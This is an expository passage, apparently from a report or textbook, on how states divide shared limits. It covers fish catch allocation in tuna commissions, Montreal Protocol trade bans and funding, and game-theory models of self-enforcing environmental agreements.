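Suppose a coastal state, C, and two distant-water states, D and E, must divide a total catch of 100,000 tonnes. In recent years D's boats caught 50,000 tonnes a year, E's 30,000 and C's 20,000. Scientists estimate that 60 per cent of the stock lives in C's zone and the rest on the high seas.

Dividing by past catch keeps each state's existing share. If the states divide by where the fish live, C receives 60,000 tonnes for its zone. They still need a rule for the 40,000 tonnes on the high seas. Suppose D and E split that amount in proportion to their past catches, five to three. A half-and-half formula averages the two results.

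| Basis | D (distant-water) | E (distant-water) | C (coastal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past catch | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Where the fish live | 25,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Half and half | 37,500 | 22,500 | 40,000 |

C's share triples between the first row and the second, although the fish and the total are the same. C could reasonably ask for more, because it too has a right to fish on the high seas. If the three states split the high-seas portion equally, C would get about 73,300 tonnes under the second rule.

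A state's past catch also depends on how catches are credited. Suppose that D caught 20,000 of its tonnes, and E 10,000 of its tonnes, inside C's zone under licences bought from C. Fisheries bodies have traditionally credited a catch to the state whose flag the boat flies, as the table does. If they credited it to the state whose waters it came from, the past catches would be 30,000 tonnes for D, 20,000 for E and 50,000 for C. The half-and-half formula would then give C 55,000 tonnes instead of 40,000.

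### When a new member arrives

Now suppose a fourth state, N, asks to join. Article 11 of the Fish Stocks Agreement lists what the members should take into account when deciding its share:

- the state of the stock and how heavily fleets already fish it
- the interests and fishing practices of new and existing members
- what each has contributed to conservation, data and research
- the needs of coastal communities that live mainly from the stock
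- the needs of coastal states whose economies depend overwhelmingly on marine life
- the interests of developing states in the region whose waters hold the fish

Like ICCAT's criteria, these factors have no weights. They also don't identify which existing members should give up fish. Starting from the half-and-half division, the members can find 10,000 tonnes for N in several ways.

| Who gives way | D | E | C | N | Total |
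|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member, by 10% | 33,750 | 20,250 | 36,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Only distant-water states | 31,250 | 18,750 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Nobody | 37,500 | 22,500 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |

The last row is the easiest to agree on, since no government has to accept a smaller quota. But if 100,000 tonnes was the most the stock could sustain, the stock will decline and all four members will later catch less. They could instead make N wait until the stock grows, or hold back a reserve for newcomers from the start, which would leave the founding members with smaller quotas even before anyone new joins.

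If the members refuse N any share, N might stay outside and fish on the high seas anyway. The Fish Stocks Agreement's access rule does not bind N unless it has joined that agreement. If the members instead reward N for the catch it has built up, other outsiders learn that they can earn a quota by fishing without permission. ICCAT tries to prevent this by instructing members, in its criteria, not to legitimise illegal, unregulated or unreported catches. Generosity to newcomers also reduces what existing members can expect to gain from leaving fish in the water today.

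The Indian Ocean yellowfin limits contain a version of the last row. Ten of the commission's 29 members fish so little yellowfin that they have no individual limit, and the total includes only 4,000 tonnes for all ten. Each may catch up to 3,000 tonnes a year, and one that catches more for two years running normally receives a limit equal to the lowest that any other member has. If all ten caught 3,000 tonnes, they would take 30,000 tonnes together, and the rules would not automatically cut anyone else's share to compensate. The commission would only have to review the measure if the overall catch exceeded the total.

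### Votes and the right to object

Voting removes the veto that consensus gives every member, but it usually leaves the losing side the right to object. At the IOTC's May 2026 session, the yellowfin limits passed by 21 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, which met the required two-thirds majority (IOTC 2026). Under the commission's founding agreement, any member then had 120 days to object, and a member that objects is not bound by the limits.

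India objected in July, which gave the other members another 60 days to object and delayed the measure's entry into force to 18 November 2026, according to a circular from IOTC (2026). Ten days after that circular, IOTC (2026) announced an objection from Somalia. If more than a third of the members object to a measure, it no longer binds even those that accepted it. FAO's lawyers advise that an objector is still bound by the previous version of a measure if that version applied to it, as IOTC (2026) explained in a paper on past objections.

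For yellowfin, the commission added a stricter test based on shares. The measure does not take effect if the objectors' limits add up to at least 15 per cent of the total (about 65,500 tonnes). India and Somalia together have 30,000 tonnes, or 6.9 per cent, so their objections alone could not stop it. The European Union has 16.7 per cent and could have stopped it by itself. IOTC (2025) lists five members that the previous plan, from 2021, did not bind: India, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia. Their new limits come to 23 per cent of the total, so together they could also have stopped the measure.

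This clause protects members that accept a limit from having to restrain themselves while large fleets ignore it. It also gives the members with the largest shares the most power to defeat the measure. To deter objections, the measure forbids members to charter vessels to or from objectors, discourages members from exporting fishing boats to objectors, and bars objectors from receiving transferred quota.

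In August Japan's delegation warned in a letter (IOTC, 2026) that objections of this kind discourage compromise and weaken the commission. This seems fair, because a government has less reason to make concessions if the state it is trying to satisfy can accept them and then object. However, members might never have agreed to majority voting without the right to object, and a state that can opt out of one measure has less reason to leave the organisation. States did accept the Montreal Protocol's adjustments without a right to object, but those mostly changed how fast everyone gave up a chemical, not who would keep a valuable share.

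### Repaying excess catch and transferring quota

A state that exceeds its share may have to repay the excess from a later year's quota. Under the new yellowfin rules, a member repays the full excess two years later, and the rate rises to 125 per cent if it exceeds its limit for two consecutive years. A member with a limit of 10,000 tonnes that caught 11,000 in both 2027 and 2028 would have its limit cut to 9,000 in 2029 and 8,750 in 2030. A member can also carry forward up to 15 per cent of its uncaught limit. If it caught 9,000 tonnes in 2027, it could add 150 tonnes to its 2029 limit.

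At the basic rate, a member that exceeds its limit can sell the extra fish now and give up the same quantity later, while the stock has fewer fish to breed in the meantime. The higher rate adds a penalty, but only for a repeated excess. The deductions also depend on honest catch reports, and they achieve nothing if the member exceeds the reduced limit too.

Transfers let a state with spare quota pass it to one that can use it. The Indian Ocean rules allow members with individual limits to transfer part or all of the following year's limit to one another by notifying the secretariat, but ICCAT's criteria forbid participants from trading or selling their quotas. Cox thinks trade could improve efficiency, since fish would go to the fleets that can catch them most profitably, and could let a newcomer buy its way in without members renegotiating every share. He also warns that poorer states may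 be unable to afford quota, a few buyers may accumulate most of it, and states that have paid for quota may resist cuts in the total.

### Fifteen years of talks in the Indian Ocean

The yellowfin limits are officially temporary. The commission has been trying for more than fifteen years to agree on a permanent system for dividing its main stocks, swordfish and four kinds of tuna. One draft, circulated with notes (IOTC, 2023), put disputed wording in brackets until the members could agree on it.

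The talks now focus on a formula with three parts. After consulting members, the committee's chair suggested that 5 to 10 per cent of each total catch could go to a basic share for members, and 10 to 25 per cent to the special needs of developing states. The remaining 65 to 85 per cent would depend on past catch or where the fish live. A basic share of 5 per cent, split equally among the 29 members, would give each less than 0.2 per cent of the total, so most of the outcome depends on how the remaining 65 to 85 per cent is divided.

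Members disagree most about how to count the catch that foreign boats took in coastal states' zones. In February 2026 the committee merged its two options into one. In the first year, X per cent of this catch would count as the coastal state's, rising to Y per cent over Z years. The committee has agreed on this structure but not on the values, and X and Y can each be anything from 0 to 100. In the example above, C's past catch could be anywhere from 20,000 to 50,000 tonnes.

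Small-scale fishing is another obstacle. The secretariat estimates that about 40 per cent of the catch of the five main species comes from fisheries it classes as artisanal or coastal, though the data are poor. Some coastal states want to exempt these fisheries permanently, to protect food supplies and their authority over their own waters. Other members fear that governments would label large vessels "artisanal" to escape the limits. The members also can't easily settle one issue at a time, because the chair treats the formula as a package and no part counts as agreed until they agree on the whole.

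By the May 2026 session, some members wanted to end the talks immediately, and others wanted to end them in 2027 unless there was clear progress. The commission agreed only to hold an online meeting in October to see whether a revised work plan was possible. IOTC's *17th Meeting of the Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria (TCAC)* (2026) gives the dates as 13 and 14 October. In May the commission also gave members five more years to submit historical catch data, which could delay the talks further.

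Meanwhile, temporary limits have much of the effect of a permanent division. The yellowfin measure disclaims any effect on future shares, but it also provides that if the total changes, every individual limit changes in proportion. Cutting the total to the 421,000 tonnes that scientists advised would reduce each of these limits by 3.6 per cent and leave those states' relative shares unchanged. Members that are content with their limits thus have little reason to hurry to agree a permanent division. *Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota* (Moosa, 2026) contrasts the European Union's 73,078 tonnes with the 47,195 tonnes for the Maldives, which hosted the meeting. However, fleets from the European Union, China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea together received only about 23 per cent of the total, so coastal states did better as a group than that comparison suggests.

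### Selling fishing days in the Pacific

Eight Pacific island states, known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, divide fishing time instead of tonnes. Since 2007 their vessel day scheme has limited how many days purse seiners (boats that surround whole schools of tuna with a net) may fish in their combined waters. Each state gets a share of these days based on past fishing in its zone and an estimate of how much tuna lives there. It sells its days to fishing companies, most of them foreign, and can trade days with the other states. A large boat uses up days faster than a small one.

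The scheme avoids the dispute over foreign boats' past catches because the shares belong to the coastal states from the start. A fleet that has bought days for twenty years has no claim to any the next year. A new fleet can enter by buying days, and no member has to give up part of its share. The island states can insist on these terms because they control the waters where so much of the tuna is. They also set a minimum price, since fleets could otherwise play one seller off against another.

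The main weakness is that a limit on fishing days does not fix the catch. If boats average 30 tonnes a day, 10,000 days yield 300,000 tonnes. If better sonar and nets raise the average to 33 tonnes, the same number of days yields 330,000. The states would have to keep cutting days as equipment improves to hold the catch steady. The scheme also covers only the members' own zones. Fishing on the high seas between them needs separate limits from the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, where the distant-water states also have votes.

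## Trade measures against outsiders and payments for joining

A national share binds only the states that accept it. Members can refuse to trade with the rest, or pay them to join. The Montreal Protocol contained trade bans from the start, and the parties added payments three years later. Fisheries bodies began using trade bans in the 1990s, mainly to deny outsiders a market for their fish.

### Bans on trading the chemicals

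Article 4 of the Protocol governs trade with non-parties. Paragraph 1 required every party to ban imports of the CFCs and halons originally covered from non-parties by 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. Paragraph 2 restricts exports. The 1987 version in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* barred only developing-country parties from exporting these substances to non-parties, starting in 1993, so the big exporters in industrial countries could continue. The current text, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, bars all parties from such exports as of 1993.

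According to the OECD, these bans were meant to make it costly to stay outside the treaty and to keep companies from moving factories to a non-party and shipping the output back. By 1997, very few such moves had been documented. The bans may have had little to do with this, since almost every country had joined by then and companies had few places to go.

Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for any substance whose limits it has not accepted, even if it is a party for others. In September 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendment. The other 91 were non-parties for the chemicals it added, and the 72 had to apply any trade ban in force on those chemicals to them.

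Under an exception in paragraph 8, parties may trade with an outsider as if it had joined, provided they collectively decide that it is fully complying with the limits and the trade rules, and it has submitted data to show this. In the 1987 version, the exception covered only imports from such a state, but it now covers exports to it as well. A government could therefore avoid the penalty by making the cuts without signing the treaty, but it would have no vote on the limits or on whether it had met them.

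### Bans on products

The Protocol counts only bulk chemicals, so a non-party could have filled refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to parties without the CFCs counting against any country's limit.

Paragraph 3 therefore required the parties to list products containing CFCs and halons and to ban imports of them from non-parties. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties had a year to impose the ban unless they had formally objected. The list covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for making foam). The parties never drew up similar lists for the chemicals they added later. The main producers had joined by then, and those chemicals were due to be phased out before the product bans could begin.

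Under paragraph 4, the parties were also to decide whether they could restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Such restrictions could have affected a very wide range of trade, including flash-frozen food and electronics, whose makers cleaned circuit boards with CFC solvents.

The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts, studied the question in 1993. It found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at great expense, and that other goods, such as electronics, contained no traces to detect. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer, since the quantities involved were small. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed that a restriction was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to keep the issue under review.

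This finding mostly concerned testing at the border. An importing country could instead have asked for a certificate describing how a factory cleaned its circuit boards, but someone would have had to check the certificates at factories in countries that had refused to join.

The possibility of a ban may have mattered even though the parties never imposed one. South Korea's CFC production grew from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thinks the country could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, a year before the parties gave up on paragraph 4. Korea had other reasons to join, including the ten extra years for developing countries and clear signals from multinational companies that CFCs were finished, so we cannot tell from its case alone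 how much the threat contributed.

### Limits on helping outsiders build plants

Paragraphs 5 and 6 require parties to discourage the export to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and forbid new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce them. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing substitutes.

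These commitments are fairly weak. Parties must discourage such sales but need not prohibit them, and the current text adds only that they must do so "to the fullest practicable extent". If a company sold a CFC plant to a non-party without public finance, its government would not have been in breach, provided it had tried to discourage the sale. The ban on public finance is firmer, and it was probably more useful for large plants, which often depend on export credit.

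### The 1993 export rule

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, exporting states could also no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their own consumption, starting on 1 January 1993. The state in the earlier example produced 140 weighted tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30. Suppose 10 of the exported tonnes went to a non-party.

- Consumption before 1993: 140 + 20 − 30 = 130
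- Consumption from 1993: 140 + 20 − 20 = 140

The state's recorded consumption has risen by 10 tonnes, although nothing has changed physically. If its limit is 130 tonnes, it must now produce or import 10 tonnes less, or sell those 10 tonnes to a buyer in a country that has joined the treaty. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers' governments to join.

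The deduction rule made sense in the 1987 text, which let industrial countries go on exporting to non-parties, but only at the expense of users at home. The outright export ban that the parties added in 1990 took effect on the same day as the rule and made it largely redundant for exporters that had ratified the change. The rule still applied to those that had not.

### How many had to join before the treaty began

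A state that cut its CFCs while its competitors waited would have borne the cost for little benefit. *Article 16* of the Protocol (Ozone Secretariat) therefore set a minimum level of participation. The Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, representing at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met. The European Community's ratification did not count in addition to those of its members.

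The consumption test was the harder one to meet. The United States used 32 per cent and the European Community 30 per cent of the combined 1986 total for the twenty major and developing consumers for which the OECD gives figures. If either had stayed out, nearly every other significant user would have had to ratify. Each therefore had a near-veto over whether the treaty took effect, but also knew that ratifying would not commit it to cutting alone.

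### Paying developing countries to join

The trade bans gave the parties much less leverage over China and India, because both had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries. In 1986 China used 46,600 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons and India used 2,390, compared with 364,000 in the United States. But the two countries had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, many of whom would soon be able to afford refrigerators. The OECD reports that both made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

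Before the parties met in London in June 1990, Brazil, China, Egypt and India were working out what compliance would cost them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record of a preparatory meeting. In London the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, at first on an interim basis. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* requires the financial mechanism to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. Industrial countries pay according to the scale used for the United Nations budget, and the money must come on top of their other aid.

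An incremental cost is the extra cost a country bears because of the treaty. Suppose a company plans a refrigerator factory that would cost $3 million using CFCs and $4 million using a substitute. The incremental cost is $1 million, and the company still has to raise the other $3 million. If the company instead has a working CFC factory and must spend $800,000 to convert it, the whole $800,000 is incremental, provided the conversion brings no other benefit.

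The word "agreed" limits what a recipient can claim. An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven industrial countries approves each project. It tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs two thirds of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the amount alone.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* set the interim fund's initial budget at $160 million for three years and allowed up to $80 million more as further countries joined. The OECD links this extra money to China, which joined in 1991, and India, which joined in 1992. The fund's capital for the period came to $240 million.

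Few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting, but membership rose quickly afterwards. The OECD concludes that the Fund brought in enough large countries to make the trade bans costly for almost everyone else. As more countries joined, an outsider had fewer places to buy the chemicals or sell its products. This seems plausible, particularly for China and India, which had said in advance what funding they wanted in return for joining. It is harder to tell how many smaller countries joined for the money and how many to avoid the trade bans, though statistical studies have tried.

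The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the Fund's grants at $4.5 billion by June 2026, for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. That is roughly $130 million a year since 1991, a modest sum for changing an industry in most of the world's countries. The Fund had paid out about $3.9 billion of the money approved by 2025.

Article 5 of the treaty states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the effective provision of finance and technology. A government that misses its limit can therefore argue that it received too little support, although the article does not state that a shortfall excuses a breach.

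The Fund had drawbacks too. The OECD reports that some countries rapidly acquired capacity to make the chemicals to claim more compensation for closing it. Every proposal to tighten the limits also became a negotiation about money. Countries in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union did not qualify as developing countries, so a separate body, the Global Environment Facility, supported them, with nearly $120 million by 1997.

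Parties still bargain over the Fund's budget every three years. For 2024 to 2026 it was $965 million, of which $525.6 million was new money, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). During the talks on the next budget, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the panel estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The Ozone Secretariat called this adequate support. The agreed total is 41 to 57 per cent of the panel's estimate, so either the estimate was too high or some work on HCFCs and HFCs will have to wait.

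### Trade rules among the parties

In 1997 the parties added rules for trade among themselves, mostly to deal with smuggling. Old air conditioners still needed CFCs after industrial countries stopped producing the chemicals, and smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled because the limits did not cover recycled supplies. One estimate put the illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year. The parties agreed to require a licence for every import and export of the controlled chemicals. They also barred any party still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it, unless the supplies were being sent for destruction.

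The parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with any party that failed to set up a licensing system. They were evidently less willing to use trade bans against one another than against outsiders.

### Refusing an outsider's fish

A non-member's boats can fish on the high seas without help from a regional fisheries body, but they usually need buyers in its member states. Atlantic bluefin tuna was a good candidate for a trade ban because most of the bluefin traded internationally went to Japan, which belonged to ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission.

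In 1992 ICCAT began to require a document with each bluefin shipment, stating which country's boat had caught the fish and where. Under its 1994 action plan, ICCAT would identify non-members whose boats were undermining its limits, ask their governments to correct the problem and, if they did not, recommend that members stop importing their bluefin. Trade records pointed to boats flying the flags of Belize, Honduras and Panama, and in 1996 ICCAT recommended bans against all three.

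Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and ICCAT lifted its ban the following year. Honduras joined in 2001, and ICCAT lifted the bluefin ban against it the same year. ICCAT added a ban on swordfish from Belize and Honduras in 1999, and Belize did not join until 2005.

ICCAT also used the measure against one of its own members. Equatorial Guinea had no bluefin quota, but its boats kept catching the fish and its government did not respond adequately to ICCAT's inquiries. ICCAT recommended a ban on the country's bluefin in 1999 and lifted it in 2004.

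Governments responded to these bans, but it is less clear that boat owners did. Many owners were based elsewhere and had registered their boats in Belize or Honduras because those countries required little of them. When one country's fish were banned, an owner could register the boat in another. In 2000 ICCAT had to recommend bans on bigeye tuna from Cambodia and from St Vincent and the Grenadines, among others. In 2002 it began to list individual boats. One list was of large vessels that members had authorised to fish. The other was of vessels known to have broken the rules, and a boat on it keeps its record when it changes flag.

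### Catch documents and port checks

A piece of tuna, like a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, usually carries no sign of how it was produced. Fisheries bodies have dealt with this through catch documentation schemes, in which the government whose flag the boat flies certifies the catch, and the certificate follows the fish through each landing and sale. Importing countries turn away fish without a certificate. Suppose a boat has a certificate for 10 tonnes and sells 6 to Japan and 4 to the United States. If another 3 tonnes turn up in Spain under the same certificate, officials who compare records can see that sales exceed the certified catch by 3 tonnes.

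The commission that manages Antarctic marine life introduced such a scheme for toothfish, an expensive deep-water fish, in 2000. ICCAT replaced its bluefin trade documents with full catch documents in 2008 and later moved them to an electronic system, which makes certificates harder to copy and reuse.

The first certificate still depends on the honesty of the flag state. Boats can also claim that they caught the fish where the rules don't apply. Soon after the toothfish scheme began, the Antarctic commission's scientists doubted boats' reports of large catches in the Indian Ocean just outside the commission's waters. Another difficulty is that many bluefin spend months fattening in cages, so the weight sold is much greater than the weight caught.

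Countries can also turn fishing boats away from their ports. The Port State Measures Agreement, which FAO members adopted in 2009 and which took effect in 2016, requires foreign fishing boats to ask permission before entering a party's port. If there is enough evidence of illegal or unregulated fishing, the party must keep the boat out or let it in only for inspection and enforcement. A boat that is let in may not land its catch or refuel if it lacks a valid licence or if inspectors find such evidence. These checks make the owner lose time and fuel, even when no one can prosecute him. Owners can avoid them by using the nearest port in a country that has not joined, or by transferring the fish to a cargo ship at sea.

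### The European Union and Faroese herring

In 2013 the European Union used a trade measure in a dispute over herring shares. Norway, Russia, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and the Union had divided the herring of the Norwegian Sea since 2007, with 5.16 per cent going to the Faroes. The Faroese government argued that more of the herring now lived in its waters and asked for a larger share. When the others did not agree, it left the arrangement and set its own 2013 limit of 105,230 tonnes.

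The total for that year was 619,000 tonnes. The Faroes' old share would have been about 31,900 tonnes. The new limit more than tripled that, to 17 per cent of the total. If the other four kept to their shares, the combined catch would be about 12 per cent over the total.

In August 2013 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 793/2013, which banned imports of herring from this stock and Northeast Atlantic mackerel if the fish were caught under Faroese control. It also closed the Union's ports to Faroese boats fishing for either. No regional body had authorised the ban. The Union was acting under its own 2012 law, which allows trade measures against countries that permit unsustainable fishing of a shared stock.

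The two sides reached an understanding in June 2014. The Faroes set a limit of 40,000 tonnes for that year, and the Union lifted its measures in August. The Faroese catch limit had fallen by more than half, which suggests that the ban had some effect. But scientists had also cut the recommended total catch to about 418,000 tonnes, and the Faroese limit was 9.6 per cent of that, nearly double the Faroes' old share.

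Unlike the boats targeted by ICCAT's bans, which had no quota, the Faroes had a recognised claim, and the dispute was about its size. The combined catch harmed the stock, so the Union could blame the Faroes for the excess only by assuming that the 2007 shares still applied. The Union was also a rival claimant to the same fish.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to do several things these measures require. Under the WTO's main agreement on goods, a member must treat every other member's products as well as it treats any other country's (Article I) and may not ban imports or exports (Article XI), with some exceptions. If a WTO member stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, a ban on its CFCs would seem to conflict with both rules, and that member would not have agreed to the treaty that overrode them.

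The defence would rest on Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. A government may not use either as a disguised trade barrier or to discriminate unjustifiably between countries in the same situation. The OECD lists several points in the Protocol's favour, including that the ozone layer is arguably an exhaustible resource, that expert assessments support the limits, and that most of the world has agreed to them. The exemption in paragraph 8 may be the most useful, because it makes a ban depend on an outsider's conduct rather than its failure to sign.

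A complainant could argue that the parties should have used the Multilateral Fund to pay outsiders before banning their goods. It could cite earlier trade panels, which had held that a measure was not "necessary" if a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

The closest guidance comes from a WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban could count as conservation but ruled against it, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. In 2001, after the United States had tried to negotiate more widely and had made its rules more flexible, the Appellate Body accepted the revised measure. The rulings seem to make trade measures easier to defend when they come out of a broad negotiation. They also weaken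 an old objection to restrictions like those in paragraph 4, which is that they depend on how a product was made rather than on the product itself, because the shrimp ban also depended on how the shrimp were caught.

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on Article 4 of the Protocol, and the OECD knew of no dispute about it by 1997. By then the 24 remaining non-parties had about 120 million people in total and no significant CFC industry. The herring ban came closer to a ruling. Denmark, acting for the Faroes, complained to the WTO in November 2013, and the WTO set up a panel in February 2014, but the settlement later that year ended the case. A dispute between the Union and Chile, which had closed its ports to Spanish swordfish boats, also ended without a ruling. It is therefore unclear whether a state may ban imports from another state for exceeding a share which that state has rejected.

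The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* notes that the rules on non-parties became much less relevant once every country had ratified the Protocol and its first four amendments. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs has made those rules relevant again, although its own ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033. The roughly twenty states still outside the amendment have until then to join or to persuade the parties that they are complying anyway. The United States and China have both accepted the amendment, so even a strictly enforced ban would not show whether such a measure can persuade a major producer to join when it is determined to stay out.

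## Formal models of when a divided limit enforces itself

Trade bans and payments change what a state gains or loses by joining a treaty. To work out how large that change has to be, economists use games in which each state does whatever leaves it best off, given what the others do.

### Ten states without a trade ban

Suppose each of N states chooses whether to abate, meaning to cut the harmful activity. Abating costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. If b is less than c, no state gains by abating alone. If c is less than Nb, the group gains whenever a state abates.

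Let N = 10, b = 2 and c = 5. A state that abates alone gets 2 − 5 = −3, so no state abates and each gets 0. If all ten abate, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15.

Now suppose some states form a coalition and do whatever is best for them as a group. The coalition is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

- With two members, one state's abatement is worth 4 to the pair and costs 5, so neither abates and every state gets 0. A third state has a reason to join, because three members would abate and get 1 each.
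- With three members, one state's abatement is worth 6 to the group, so all three abate. Each member gets 1 and each outsider gets 6. If a member leaves, the other two stop abating and it gets 0, so it stays. An outsider that joined would get 8 − 5 = 3 instead of 6, so it stays out.
- With four members, each gets 3. A member that leaves gets 6, because the other three still abate, so it leaves.

Any larger coalition fails for the same reason as the coalition of four, which is that a state saves 5 by leaving and loses only 2. Three states therefore cooperate, and the ten together get 45 out of a possible 150. Each of the three would rather be one of the seven outsiders, and the game does not determine which states cooperate.

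In this kind of game, the stable number of cooperating states is c/b, rounded up to a whole number, however many states there are (Karp and Sakamoto 2018, *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*). If b rises to 4, only two states cooperate, although full cooperation would be worth 35 to each. If b falls to 0.6, nine cooperate, but each member gains only 0.4. Karp and Sakamoto show that the conclusion economists have often drawn from such examples, that states cooperate least when cooperation is worth most, depends on the assumed costs and fails under other reasonable assumptions.

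Barrett reached a similarly gloomy result in his 1994 paper on self-enforcing agreements, where states can also choose how much to abate. In one of his examples, which FAO works through with ten countries, three again sign and achieve about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that the early models typically produced coalitions of two or three. Allowing countries to differ can produce larger coalitions, but in one such model the extra members contributed little.

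### Adding a trade ban

Suppose the treaty now requires members to abate and to stop trading with outsiders, and that each broken trade link costs both sides t = 1. A state is deciding whether to join when m others already have. If it joins, it bears the net cost of abating (5 − 2 = 3) and loses trade with the 9 − m states still outside. If it stays out, it loses trade with the m members. Joining pays when

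b − c + t(2m − N + 1) ≥ 0.

With these numbers the left side is 2m − 12, so joining pays once six others have joined.

| Others that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

Universal membership is now stable, because a state that left would see its payoff fall from 15 to 9. Having no members at all is also stable, because a state that joined alone would lose trade with everyone. The tipping point is at six other members, where a state does equally well inside or outside. With fewer it prefers to be outside, and with more it prefers to be inside.

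This is a simplified illustration of an argument Scott Barrett made in 1997 about trade sanctions in environmental treaties. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) analyse a similar model, in which members put tariffs on outsiders and outsiders retaliate. They show that the tipping point always lies above half of the other states. A state that thinks each of the other nine is as likely to join as not will expect 4.5 to join, and will stay out. Raising t lowers the tipping point towards half, but no further. If t is below one third, a state does better outside even when all nine others have joined, so the ban achieves nothing.

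### Why a minimum number of members matters

A minimum participation clause can get states past the tipping point. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified it. A state that ratifies early risks nothing, because it owes nothing until six others ratify. Once seven have ratified, each of the remaining three gains by joining. The Montreal Protocol's ratification threshold gave early ratifiers the same protection, whether or not its negotiators thought of it in these terms.

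Such a clause would not reliably replace the trade ban, because states that had ratified could gain by dropping it. If the treaty in the basic game took effect only with all ten states, each would have to choose between 15 with the treaty and 0 without it. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would get 13 each by going ahead anyway and nothing by keeping to the clause. The tenth can expect them to go ahead, which would give it 18. With the trade ban, a threshold of seven doesn't depend on a threat that members wouldn't carry out, since a member of a smaller group would rather leave than carry on.

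Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar clause on students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for small sums of money. In one version, one player's vote was enough to make everyone's trade conditional on contributing to the common good. In the other, the condition needed a large enough majority, and those who voted for it had to contribute. When little trade was at stake, all twenty groups in the first version tried the condition, but fewer than half made it work. In the second version, only 40 per cent of groups adopted it at the first vote, but 75 per cent had done so by the last vote, and everyone in those groups contributed. Governments may behave differently from students, but the results suggest that the clause makes failure less likely, though adoption is slower at first.

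### What makes the threat credible

A trade ban also hurts the states that impose it. Once an outsider has refused to join, members may therefore prefer to keep trading with it, and an outsider that expects this has no reason to fear the threat of a ban.

Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem mainly because of leakage, the movement of production to states outside a treaty. Leakage makes free riding more harmful to members, which gives them a reason to punish it. Suppose nine of the ten states have joined and continue to trade with the tenth. Factories move there, and their output cancels 0.6 of one state's abatement. Each member loses 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would lose by banning trade, so the nine do better by carrying out their threat to ban it. If leakage cancelled less than half of one state's abatement, they would do better by continuing to trade.

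Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, because they cost more to carry out. *Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization* (Naghavi, 2010) presents a model in which the threat of a punitive tariff secures compliance without the tariff ever being used, provided the required standards are not too strict for the damage the pollution does.

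Who carries out the punishment also matters. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett points out that the country had to impose this penalty on itself, and could first demand a generous limit for that period. Repayment of excess catch in the Indian Ocean has a similar weakness. By contrast, when the United States kept steel tariffs that the WTO had ruled against, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start in December 2003.

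If a threat works, members never have to carry it out. This makes the theory hard to check against the ozone treaty, because the record would look much the same whether everyone joined for fear of the ban or would have joined without it.

### Blocs, and other objections to sanctions

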